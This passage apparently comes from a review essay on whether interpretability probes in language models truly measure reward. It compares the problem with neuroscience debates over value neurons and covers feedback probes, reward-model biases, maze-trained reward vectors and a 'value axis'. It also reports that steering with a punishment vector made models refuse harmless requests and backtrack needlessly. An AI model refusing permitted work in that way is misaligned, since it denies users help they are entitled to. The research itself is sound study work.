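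An experimenter can easily run the wrong test by steering the model with the probe's own weights. A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds up the results, giving a reading w·h. Adding αw to the activations raises the reading by α(w·w). This happens for any w, even one chosen at random, so the rise isn't evidence that the probe measures the attribute in Borsboom's definition, which here is the model's prediction of its score.

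A more informative experiment changes something that ought to affect the prediction. The experimenter can keep the answer fixed and change what the grader accepts, making sure that information about the change is available to the model. The reading should then change if the state encodes predicted reward, but not if the state encodes correctness. The test also requires changing the state and checking whether behaviour that depends on the predicted score changes. For example, a model that has learned to revise answers with low predicted scores should revise more often when the experimenter lowers the prediction.

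More revision would not be enough by itself, because a model might also revise an answer that it represents as wrong. The two explanations predict different results when the model has information that the answer key contains a misprint and has written the misprinted number. A model that revises based on predicted reward should leave that answer alone, while one that revises based on correctness should change it. If copying in the relevant state from a run with a corrected key makes the reward-based model start revising, that is evidence that the state carries the predicted score and that the model uses it. The experimenter still has to check that the copied state did not also change the model's representation of whether the answer is right.

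The causal definition also treats validity as all or nothing, which may be a poor fit for neural networks. A network's internal state might track correctness on most tasks but track the grader's rule on a few where the two often differed during training. Under Borsboom's account, we have to decide whether that state is the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl would ask how much of the state's variation reward explains, and on which tasks.

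## Reward neurons in the brain

Decades before anyone looked for reward inside a language model, neuroscientists found neurons that fire more when an animal expects something it likes, and they had trouble establishing what those neurons encode. They still disagree, even though they can record from the cells directly and control what each animal is offered. Interpretability researchers have borrowed labels such as "value neuron" from this work.

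### Reward, attention and motivation

In 1999, two neuroscientists at the University of Fribourg published recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, in macaques. At the start of each trial, a picture showed the monkey which of two levers to touch and which food it would get for doing so. In separate trials where they could choose between two foods, the monkeys nearly always took raisins over apple and apple over cereal.

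One neuron fired strongly before the monkey received apple if the other food in that block of trials was cereal, but not if it was raisins. The apple was the same in both blocks, so the neuron wasn't responding only to its taste or appearance. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between foods, 40 responded differently depending on the other food in the block. Most of the 40 fired more for whichever food the monkey preferred, and 13 fired more for the other one. Very few responses to the pictures depended on whether the target was on the left or the right.

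These controls make sights, tastes and movements unlikely explanations, but they don't rule out motivation. The monkeys' reaction times differed between rewards, which the experimenters took as evidence that the monkeys knew which reward was coming. But the difference also suggests that the monkeys were more alert or eager on some trials than others. A neuron that tracked eagerness could have produced much the same recordings.

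Maunsell raised a general version of this objection in *Neuronal representations of cognitive state* (2004). Experimenters usually get an animal to attend to something by rewarding it, and animals pay more attention when the reward is larger. Attention and expected reward therefore rise together in standard tasks, and a change in firing could reflect either. In *Neuronal correlates of selective attention and effort in visual area V4* (2022), Ghosh and Maunsell controlled monkeys' attention and effort independently, sometimes by changing the difficulty of the task and sometimes by changing the size of the reward. Both methods had the same effects on V4 neurons, which suggests that a larger reward can change a neuron's firing simply because the animal attends more or tries harder.

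Roesch and Olson (2004) separated value from motivation by adding a threat. Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, a review that Roesch co-wrote, describe the experiment. Monkeys had to remember a location and look towards it after a delay. Two cues at the start of each trial indicated how much juice the monkey would get if it succeeded and how long a time-out it would face if it failed. Roesch and Olson used three of the four possible combinations:

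| Trial type | Juice for success | Time-out for failure | Firing if the neuron encodes value | Firing if it encodes motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 3 drops | 1 second | Highest | High |
| Neutral | 1 drop | 1 second | Middle | Low |
| Large penalty | 1 drop | 8 seconds | Lowest | High |

The monkeys' behaviour confirmed that the threat of a large penalty motivated them. They avoided the penalty when they could choose, but when threatened with it they responded faster and made fewer errors than on neutral trials, as they did for a large reward. Average firing across 176 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex followed the value column. In the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, average firing across 135 neurons followed the motivation column.

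The results also count against the simpler reading that the orbitofrontal neurons encoded the amount of juice. The monkeys could earn one drop on both neutral and large-penalty trials, and they would have earned it slightly more often on large-penalty trials because they made fewer errors under threat. Yet orbitofrontal firing was lowest on large-penalty trials.

An average over many neurons can hide a mixture of different responses, though. Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, ran a similar experiment on rats, with bitter quinine as the penalty. They recorded from the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward. Of 111 neurons that fired more when the rat smelled an odour signalling the stakes, 57 also fired more when the reward arrived, and as a group these followed value.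 Another 34 fired less when the reward arrived, and these followed motivation. The division was far from clean, since 30% of neurons in the value group fired significantly less when quinine was a risk than when only a small reward was at stake, but 7% fired significantly more.

### Slow drift that looks like value

A separate line of research looked for neurons that encode action values, meaning the reward an animal expects from each action open to it. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions that pay off with different probabilities, and the probabilities change from one block of trials to the next. Researchers assume that the animal updates its estimate Q for an action each time it tries that action:

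Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α · [R(t) − Q(t)]

R is 1 if the trial was rewarded and 0 if not, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a reward and falls to 0.495 if the next attempt fails. The probability of choosing action 1 then depends on the difference between Q₁ and Q₂. Researchers fit this model to an animal's choices, calculate both values for every trial, and run a regression on each neuron's spike count:

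spikes(t) = b₀ + b₁Q₁(t) + b₂Q₂(t) + error

Researchers classify the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of b₁ and b₂ is statistically significant. With a 5% threshold, a neuron unrelated to the task should pass this test 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Studies of the striatum reported that between 10% and 40% of neurons passed, depending on the threshold. Most neuroscientists came to accept that the striatum represents action values.

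Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested this method on simulated neurons that could not have encoded the action values in the regression. Each neuron's firing rate took a small random step up or down on each trial, and the action values came from an unrelated simulated session. The regression classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode action values, with realistic noise, so in these simulations passing the test gave no evidence of which kind a neuron was.

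They then did the same with real recordings, again pairing the neurons with unrelated simulated values:

| Source of the activity | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons with randomly drifting rates | 42% |
| Motor cortex of an awake monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats (including part of the striatum) | 43% |

The false positives arise because the test treats trials as independent. Action values change slowly, since animals learn over many trials, and firing rates often drift slowly too. If a neuron's firing rate happens to rise while action 1 is becoming more rewarding, the coincidence can last for dozens of trials, and the test counts each one as separate evidence. A session of 174 trials, the average in the simulations, may therefore contain only a few independent comparisons between firing rate and action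 value.

Longer sessions don't solve the problem. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives didn't fall. For a neuron whose activity drifts as a random walk, that share should rise, because the coefficient needed to pass the test shrinks as the number of trials grows, while the drift doesn't average out.

Some earlier researchers had tried to avoid this danger by shuffling each neuron's spike counts within blocks in one study, and by adding the spike counts from previous trials to the regression in another. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that both methods still misclassified many unrelated neurons, since neither removes all of the slow drift. They propose comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from many other sessions. A genuine action-value neuron should fit its own session unusually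 well, whereas a drifting neuron should fit the others about equally well. This test passed about 10% of the simulated drifting neurons, which is close to chance, and 29% of the genuine ones.

They applied the new test to published recordings from the basal ganglia of rats. The standard regression, with a stricter threshold of 1%, had classified 32% of the neurons as encoding action values. The new test classified 3.6%, not far above the roughly 2% expected by chance.

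Their other remedy is to mix the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, with a coloured cue to show the animal which ones apply. Once the animal has learned the probabilities, the experimenter has to run the regression on their true values. Using values estimated from the animal's choices would bring back the false positives, because those estimates still change gradually as the animal learns.

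### Values or just a tendency to choose?

Even a neuron with a real connection to the task may not encode action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learned by REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. The animal stored a single number, which set the probability of choosing action 1, and adjusted it after each reward without estimating the value of either action. It still learned to choose well, and one could fit the Q-learning model to its choices and calculate "action values" that it had never used.

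The regression classified 38% of neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing action 1 as action-value neurons. This probability rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂, so such a neuron should correlate with both. But spike counts are noisy, so often only one of the two correlations reached significance, and the method treated the nonsignificant one as zero. Adding the animal's actual choice to the regression only reduced this share to 36%.

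The proposed solution uses the sum and the difference of the two action values. A neuron that encodes the probability of choice should follow the difference and ignore the sum. A neuron that encodes how good the situation is overall should do the opposite, and an action-value neuron should follow both. This works only if the sum and difference are themselves uncorrelated. Their covariance is

Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂)

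so the experimenter has to choose reward probabilities that vary equally for the two actions. In simulations with randomly mixed trials, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of neurons that encoded the probability of choice and 0.2% of drifting ones.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein admit that this rules out only some alternative explanations. A neuron might encode some other combination, such as Q₁ minus half of Q₂, and researchers would have to decide in advance whether that counts as an action value. They trace the confusion to the null hypothesis. Researchers had been rejecting the hypothesis that a neuron is unrelated to the task and treating that as support for one particular explanation, even though many others remained possible.

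### Reanalyses and newer recordings

The main reply came from a group whose earlier findings were in question. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats that had chosen between the two arms of a maze. They first checked several tests on simulated neurons without value signals. A conventional test classified more than 10% of these as action-value neurons, compared with an expected 5%. This inflation was much smaller than Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had found.

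This is partly because the simulated neurons drifted less. Shin and colleagues matched them to the correlation between neighbouring trials in their recordings, using a process in which only about a tenth of a fluctuation remains after ten trials. But Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argue that the harmful correlations last for tens of trials, so this check may have been too easy.

The results on the real recordings are more persuasive. Besides comparing sessions, Shin and colleagues split each neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies and shifted the waves at random. This preserves the amount of slow and fast fluctuation but destroys any alignment with task events. Action-value signals exceeded those in the scrambled data in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Comparing sessions gave lower numbers, though still above chance in several areas, including other parts of the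 striatum.

Shin and colleagues also argue that comparing a neuron's fit across sessions can be too strict a test. Their blocks were all about 40 trials long, and the better arm always switched sides between blocks, so action values from different sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposite directions. A genuine action-value neuron would also fit the values from many other sessions quite well, which makes its fit to its own session harder to distinguish.

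In their reply, Shin and colleagues concede more about what the neurons encode. Depending on the area, 26% to 63% of the action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, and 13% to 43% followed the difference. In several areas, the sum and difference were more strongly represented than the individual action values. Recordings from monkeys gave similar results in a task that mixed the values at random, so slow drift can't explain them. Shin and colleagues suggest that most neurons carry varying mixtures of these signals. If so, there is good evidence for value-related activity in the striatum, but calling a particular cell an "action-value neuron" is often a simplification.

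More recent work builds in these controls from the start. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues recorded from four brain areas while two macaques made pairs of linked choices. Their regression included a steady ramp, its higher powers and several sine waves to absorb slow drift. They then paired each neuron's activity with the trials of a different session and found no significant encoding of any variable of interest. With the correct sessions, neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate, part of the striatum, encoded the estimated values of the monkeys' choices.

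In Miranda and colleagues' study, drift controls couldn't remove a correlation created by the task. The monkeys' first choice usually led to one set of options but sometimes to another, and neurons responded to the usual outcome much as they did to a high reward. A reviewer pointed out that this similarity might be inevitable, since the monkeys chose the action whose usual outcome they expected to bring a high reward. The researchers agreed that the task created this correlation. They added a permutation test that preserved the correlation, and the similarity remained significant, but they also reworded the paper to clarify that the neurons were probably responding to expected reward in both cases.

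There is now some causal evidence too. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected, and a long-standing theory is that this signal creates action values in the striatum. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, experimenters recorded 5,109 striatal cells in mice and found that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to produce action-value signals in some of those cells. A causal account of validity requires this kind of intervention. But the values still came from a fitted Q-learning model, so the signals could instead reflect the probability of choosing an action, unless the task separates that probability from value.

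### The same problems in a reward probe

Activations in a language model also change gradually. Suppose researchers record the activation along a direction at every token of 100 completions, each 500 tokens long, and correlate it with reward. They have 50,000 activations but only 100 rewards, and neighbouring activations resemble each other. A test that treats all 50,000 as independent will find "significant" reward directions nearly everywhere. The researchers should build the null distribution by swapping rewards between whole completions. Shuffling rewards token by token would give a misleading null, because tokens in the same completion would no longer share a reward, and that shared reward helps produce the false positives. The researchers should also keep all of a completion's tokens in either the probe's training set or its test set. Otherwise, the probe could score well by recognising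 which completion a token came from.

Comparisons across training carry a similar risk. Average reward usually rises during training, and so may answer length or anything else that training changes steadily. A feature that grows over the same period will correlate with reward whatever it encodes. Researchers can check for this by comparing the feature with the reward curve from a separate training run, just as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared neurons with other sessions. But if reward rises in every run, the curves will be alike and the test may miss a real reward feature, the weakness Shin and colleagues identified.

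A suitable null shows only that a direction is related to something in the task. To find out whether it is related to reward or to a rival variable, researchers have to vary the two separately. In the earlier example, correctness and reward hardly varied separately because they agreed on 95% of outputs. If the experimenter instead rewards half of the correct answers and half of the wrong answers, the two no longer correlate. Roesch and Olson used the same principle when they paired a small reward with a large penalty, and researchers can extend it to networks by changing which outputs earn reward during training.

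## Probes for human feedback in preference-tuned models

*Beyond Training Objectives* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first attempts to read a learned reward from a language model's activations. A revised version, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, appeared at NeurIPS 2024. Marks and colleagues wanted to know whether models trained on human feedback learn the preferences behind it. They use "learned feedback patterns" to mean the differences in a model's activations that training causes and that make its outputs score better. The 2023 version used the term "implicit reward model", which differs from the implicit reward calculated from output probabilities.

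### How the probes worked

In the main experiment, Marks and colleagues used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive):

reward = (sum of the ratings of the words in the text) / 5, limited to between −10 and 10

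The rating of "great" is 3.1, so each use of the word adds 0.62 to the reward.

Marks and colleagues then picked the five layers whose weights had changed most and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. The probe took the autoencoders' outputs as input, so it was easier to see which features its predictions relied on.

A probe trained on the VADER ratings could have learned them from its labels, regardless of what the model had learned. Marks and colleagues instead derived the labels from the model's activations. They wrote sets of three texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and measured how far the activations at "great" and at "awful" were from those at "okay". They assumed that a larger distance indicated stronger feedback. Distances can't be negative, so they put a minus sign in front of the distance for the negative word.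 They then trained a linear regression to predict these signed distances and compared its rescaled predictions with the VADER ratings.

The experimenters therefore set the sign of every label. Even if a model had learned to treat "awful" as a high-scoring word, the word's label would still have been negative. The 2023 version acknowledges this possible contamination but argues that choosing clearly positive and negative words mostly avoids it, though this means training the probe on extreme cases.

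Only the size of the distance comes from the model, and it reflects every difference between "great" and "okay", including how common each word is. Marks and colleagues reply that across a large and varied dataset, the only consistent difference should be the one they built into the texts, which in their example is sentiment.

### What the probes recovered

| | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | GPT-Neo-125m |
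|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward before training | 0.26 | −0.27 | 0.68 |
| Average reward after training | 2.07 | 1.95 | 1.43 |
| Average reward after training and ablation | 1.96 | 1.69 | 1.43 |
| Rank correlation between probe and VADER (Kendall's τ) | 0.042 | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| Positive words given the right sign | 81.4% | 82.4% | 76.4% |
| Negative words given the right sign | 92.2% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

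Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Even for Pythia-160m, the only model with a statistically significant correlation (p = 0.014), the probe and VADER put only about 55% of pairs in the same order. Marks and colleagues suggest that predicting a separate score for every word may be too hard for a linear probe. They also found that the probe's predictions were more accurate for words the trained model used often, which might mean that the model never learned the ratings of rarer words. But words that a model uses often are probably also common in its pretraining text, so this pattern could have existed before the reward training.

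The sign accuracies look much better but are hard to reconcile with the correlations. If half the words were positive, the sign accuracies for Pythia-160m would produce a τ of more than 0.35, even if the probe ordered the words within each sign at random. Perhaps the two results come from different sets of words. A correct sign is also weak evidence about feedback, because the experimenters put the signs into the labels. On negative words alone, where the sign cannot raise the correlation, τ was 0.02 for Pythia-70m and about 0.10 for the other two models, and none of the three correlations was significant at the 5% level.

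To validate the probes, Marks and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe autoencoder features and classify which were relevant to the training task. Depending on the model, the features classified as relevant were active on 14% to 20% of the inputs for which the probe predicted strongly positive feedback, compared with 4% to 9% for the average feature. This is some evidence of convergent validity. But GPT-4's task was to find features related to positive sentiment, and the probe was trained on positive and negative words, so the two methods would also agree if both had found only sentiment.

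Marks and colleagues also ablated the features that GPT-4 picked out. In Pythia-160m, this reduced the average reward by 0.26, or about 12% of what the model had gained from training. The loss was about 6% in Pythia-70m and zero in GPT-Neo-125m. They don't report ablating the same number of randomly chosen features, so the drops may not be specific to the features GPT-4 picked. Removing features that detect opinions about films could also make reviews less positive without affecting any representation of reward.

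### When the reward is a sentiment score

In the film-review experiment, a word's sentiment rating is also its contribution to the reward, so comparing single words cannot distinguish a representation of sentiment from one of reward. The 2023 version describes the probe as eliciting the model's "representation of sentiment (and thus reward in the context of this experiment)", equating the two.

Language models also represent sentiment before any training on rewards. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models that had only been pretrained. Using a few dozen adjectives, they found similar sentiment directions with five different methods. In Pythia-1.4b, they copied the activation along one of these directions between phrases of opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's judgement of the phrase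 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. So a pretrained model can contain a sentiment direction that affects its outputs, and a probe trained on positive and negative words would probably find it.

The obvious control is to train the same probe on each model's checkpoint from before reward training. The definition of a learned feedback pattern seems to require this, since it refers to differences caused by training. But Marks and colleagues report only a baseline probe with random weights, which had a τ of −0.037. Comparing the trained probe with this baseline can show whether the probe learned anything from its labels, but it can't tell us if reward training taught the model anything.

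Marks and colleagues compared features before and after training in a smaller experiment on Pythia-70m, where a sentiment classifier was the grader. GPT-4's descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 of 50 features in the trained model and 13 of 50 in the original. A difference of this size could be due to chance. The researchers point out that GPT-4 had seen the features respond only to film reviews, so it may have described general sentiment features as being about films. They conclude that these data can't show that the model "properly internalized" its reward model.

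The VADER reward does differ from sentiment once words form phrases. The formula ignores context, so "great" adds 0.62 to the reward even in "far from great". Tigges and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 27 negated phrases such as "You never fail". Between the first and tenth layers, the negated word's activation along the sentiment direction changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction. A prediction of the VADER reward should not reverse in this way, so testing the probes on negated phrases could have helped to separate reward from sentiment without training new models.

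### Opposite preferences, same texts

Marks and colleagues also trained models using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no numerical reward. The preferred response was the more helpful and harmless one in a dataset from Anthropic, and the more toxic one in a second dataset. They used the same three models plus Gemma-2b, and the probes only had to classify texts as positive or negative. The probes' accuracy was between 99.8% and 100% for every model on both tasks.

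However, the experimenters used Llama-3-8b instead of human feedback to grade existing texts for toxicity, danger and bias. They used the grades to create positive, neutral and negative rewrites, and swapped the positive and negative labels for the toxicity task. So a probe that detected only toxicity could score nearly 100% on both tasks. The rewrites also didn't vary helpfulness separately, although models trained on the Anthropic dataset are rewarded for it.

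Information about toxicity probably comes from pretraining as well. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares GPT-2 before and after DPO training that made it less toxic. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, including the vectors that promote toxic text. Those vectors still had that effect when activated, so the model had learned to avoid toxic outputs while keeping most of the mechanisms that produce them.

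These two tasks came close to a much stronger test, because they produced copies of the same starting model with opposite preferences. Researchers could train a probe on the copy that prefers harmless text and apply it unchanged to the copy that prefers toxic text. Its classifications should stay the same if it reads toxicity and reverse if it reads predicted reward. Marks and colleagues instead trained a new probe for each copy and reversed the labels between copies, so the probes should be accurate under either hypothesis.

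### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Later work on reward models gives another reason to compare a trained network with its starting point. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score a large set of words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Each reward model was built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Llama-based reward models tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models in the study showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

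Developers may have used different preference data for the two families, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and gaps still remained between both families and reward models built from Qwen, a third family. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed considerably after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

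Two networks can learn from the same preferences and encode noticeably different ones. Researchers who find a preference signal after training can't assume that it came from the feedback.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of preference a reward model can distinguish. They froze each reward model and trained linear classifiers on its final hidden state to judge responses for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model ranked near the top on all six. One of the best averaged 79.6% on the easier, two-way version of the test, compared with 75.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was built from.

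Both averages are less impressive than they look. Two other reward models, with 2 billion and 13 billion parameters, have almost the same six accuracies, averaging 74.4%, most likely because their probes always chose the more common label.

The effect is clearer for harmlessness, on which those two reward models scored 54.5%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.4%, and the reward model built from it scored 90.9%. If guessing would score 54.5%, the starting model already had about 70% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The true share may be lower, because Huo and colleagues say in one place that they had also trained their baseline models on preference data.

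### Reward inside the grader and inside the policy

A typical reward model computes its score with a linear layer, so it contains a linear reward direction by construction, and steering along that direction changes the output. Researchers can still learn a lot by studying what the score depends on. For instance, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the features that most raise or lower the output of a 7-billion-parameter preference model.

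A policy does not output a reward score, and it can learn to write high-scoring text without calculating one. Finding a reward direction in a policy would therefore be more surprising than finding one in a reward model, and the claim would need evidence that the policy computes a score it was not built to output.

"Reward" also refers to different things in a reward model and in the policy trained with it. The reward model's output becomes the training reward only when developers use it to train a policy, and the policy does not receive the reward model's activations. A feature inside the reward model is therefore evidence about how that model works. If the policy contains a similar feature, both networks may have inherited it from the same pretrained model.

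Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy with PPO. They found that probe accuracy on the reward models correlated above 0.8 with how often the policies' responses won comparisons on the matching kind of preference. But the reward models were trained on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and more data could have improved both probe accuracy and win rates.

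The differences Christian and colleagues found suggest a more direct test. Researchers could train a Gemma policy with a Llama-based reward model and check whether a supposed reward direction in the policy starts to rank achievement words above relationship words. If the direction keeps Gemma's original ranking while the policy's answers change, it probably doesn't represent the training reward. If the ranking changes too, researchers would still have to show that the direction represents the expected score and not just the policy's new tendency to choose those words.

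## Reward and punishment directions learned in a maze

In the film-review experiments, the reward was a measure of sentiment, so reward and sentiment were hard to separate. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used a task with almost no emotional content. They trained several language models to move through a maze made of emoji, then looked for directions in the activations that distinguished rewarded moves from punished ones. Those directions affected the models' behaviour on tasks unrelated to mazes.

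### From maze tiles to two vectors

On each turn the model moved in one of four directions. A tile with a triangular ruler emoji gave a positive reward, one with a card index gave a negative reward, and one with a receipt was neutral. Han and colleagues picked emoji with similar emotional associations so that only the reward would make one tile better than another.

After training, they averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile. If a₊, a₋ and a₀ are the averages for the rewarded, punished and neutral tiles, the reward vector is

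v₊ = a₊ − (a₋ + a₀)/2

and the punishment vector v₋ swaps a₊ and a₋. The activations come from the choice of a move, so they are closer to a prediction of reward than to a memory of it.

The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests a single scale from bad to good, but this is partly a result of how the vectors are calculated. With only two kinds of tile, each vector would be one average minus the other, so they would be exact opposites whatever the model encoded. Including the neutral tile only partly removes this effect. If the model had a separate detector for each of the other two tiles, so that a₊ and a₋ differed from a₀ by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the cosine similarity between v₊ and v₋ would still be −0.8, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (exact opposites).

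Subtracting only a₀ from each average avoids this problem, because separate detectors would then give a cosine of 0. Han and colleagues also tried this, and the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. Han has since explained that the neutral activations lie between the other two, although the three averages form more of a triangle than a straight line. So the models seem to place the tiles on something like a common scale. But reward, value, correctness and emotional tone all have a good end and a bad end, and the geometry is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

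### Effects outside the maze

Multiplying a vector by the matrix that converts a model's final activations into token scores shows which tokens the vector favours. The punishment vector favoured tokens related to failure and impossibility, and it aligned with directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse harmless requests, and backtrack far more than their reasoning called for. The reward vector showed the opposite pattern.

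On mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the reward vector was also more active on correct answers and the punishment vector on wrong ones. This held among answers the models gave with similar confidence, so the vectors do not simply measure confidence.

Han and colleagues conclude that the two vectors are the ends of a "functional welfare axis", an internal estimate of how well the system is achieving its goals. The word "functional" limits the claim to behaviour, and they do not claim that the models experience anything.

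### Which controls bear on reward

The results held across model families and sizes, with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether training updated all of the weights or a small set of added ones. This makes them unlikely to be a quirk of one setup, but it says little about what the axis encodes. Some of the other findings help more:

| Finding | If the axis is a record of the maze reward | If training recruited an existing estimate of how things are going |
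|---|---|---|
| Effects survive swapping the rewarded and punished emoji | Expected | Expected |
| The axis distinguishes maze tiles only after maze training | Expected | Expected |
| Steering changes refusals and confidence outside the maze | Not expected | Expected |
| Effects largely persist when supervised fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning | Not expected | Expected |
| Steering works in models that never trained on the maze | Not expected | Expected |

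The emoji swap is an important control because it rules out a preference for the ruler emoji over the card index emoji as the explanation. It doesn't distinguish between the accounts in the two columns, though, because the rewarded tile is the good tile under both.

The last row covers two different tests that Han and colleagues ran with untrained models. When they repeated the whole extraction on a model that had never trained on the maze, the resulting vectors had little emotional structure. But when they added a trained model's vectors to the untrained model, the effects on sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal all appeared. So the untrained model already had a direction with these effects, but maze tiles didn't activate it until the model was trained on the maze.

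The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained. Developers usually reward instruction-tuned models for correct answers, so an axis that tracks correctness in those models could be left over from earlier reward training. This explanation doesn't apply to models that were only pretrained, unless their pretraining text included outputs from reward-trained models.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example moves, with no grader scoring the model's own attempts. In the update rule from the first section, Ψ is then 1 for every token in the examples, which leaves no differences in score for the model to record. Steering already worked before any maze training, when the implicit reward such a model could be said to have is zero for every output, so that reward can't explain why steering worked then.

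These findings fit valence, meaning how good or bad something is, much better than they fit a record of this particular reward.

### What could still favour a reward reading

An existing representation can acquire a new use. The axis separates the maze tiles by reward only because of the training, so by Harding's first criterion it now carries information about the maze reward. However, the experiments never separate reward from success, because the rewarded tile is also the tile that the model has learned to reach.

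An experimenter could tell the trained model that its goal is now to reach a card index. Values along the axis should then become higher for card indexes if the axis estimates progress towards the current goal, but stay higher for rulers if it predicts the score from training. Tiles with different rewards would also help, because a reward prediction should be higher for a tile worth 5 than for one worth 1, even if the model reaches both just as reliably.

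Han has acknowledged that functional welfare may be only part of what reward acts on. Researchers could look for the rest by removing the part of the reward vector that lies along emotion directions, then checking whether the remainder still predicts rewards in new mazes.

A reader raised a related problem with Han in public. The tests show that the vectors follow the last tile of a trajectory, the sequence of moves through the maze, but leave open whether they also follow the trajectory's total reward. Suppose a ruler is worth 1, a card index −1 and a receipt 0. A route that crosses two card indexes and ends on a ruler has a total reward of −1, while one that crosses three rulers and ends on a receipt has a total of 3. A vector that follows the last tile would rank the first route higher, and one that follows total reward would rank the second higher. A vector for value would depend on the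 tiles still ahead, not on either total.

Han answered, "I don't know", but expected the vectors to separate high-reward from low-reward trajectories and planned to test this. The same reader asked whether a trained model regards itself as seeking the rewarded tile. Han had results on this but found them unclear and left them out of the paper. Han's tentative view was that the model doesn't like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although nobody had studied this rigorously. That would fit an estimate tied to current goals and a prediction of the maze score equally well, since outside the maze there is no reason to reach a ruler and no score to predict.

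### A value axis from feedback in the prompt

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B without training it further. They used another model to write 300 conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a metaphor", and sees +1 or −1 after each attempt. To get the direction, they took the first paragraph the assistant wrote after discovering the rule, averaged the activations before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule, and subtracted the first average from the second.

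For rules not used to build the direction, a randomly chosen token from after that point scored higher than one from before it more than 95% of the time. Tokens after the point also come later in the paragraph, so position alone could explain this result. Later tests are harder to explain by position. In attempts at 455 competition mathematics problems, the activation was lower in solutions that backtracked, and it fell sharply just before the model changed its approach. It was also usually higher for correct code than for corrupted versions of the same code.

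Steering upwards made the model backtrack less and say more often that its answer was right. It also answered yes less often when asked whether its answer was incorrect, so the direction doesn't simply favour agreement. These effects resemble those of the maze vectors, although Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed.

They then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from lists of options. The preferred word had the highest reading on the value axis in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the reading rose about 25 times as much for a copy's preferred word as for the words that other copies preferred. Training on different preferences therefore changes what activates the axis, although another word still had the highest reading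 in most trials.

The rise also spread to coding tasks. When Jiang and colleagues asked these copies to use their preferred word in variable names, the copies wrote code with fewer comments and explanations, as they would under upward steering. The rise makes no sense there as a prediction of score, because a program's predicted score shouldn't depend on whether a variable is called "grapefruit".

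The axis doesn't behave like a preference either. Raising one option's score on the axis while the model read the list didn't make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the option is.

### Preferences between tasks

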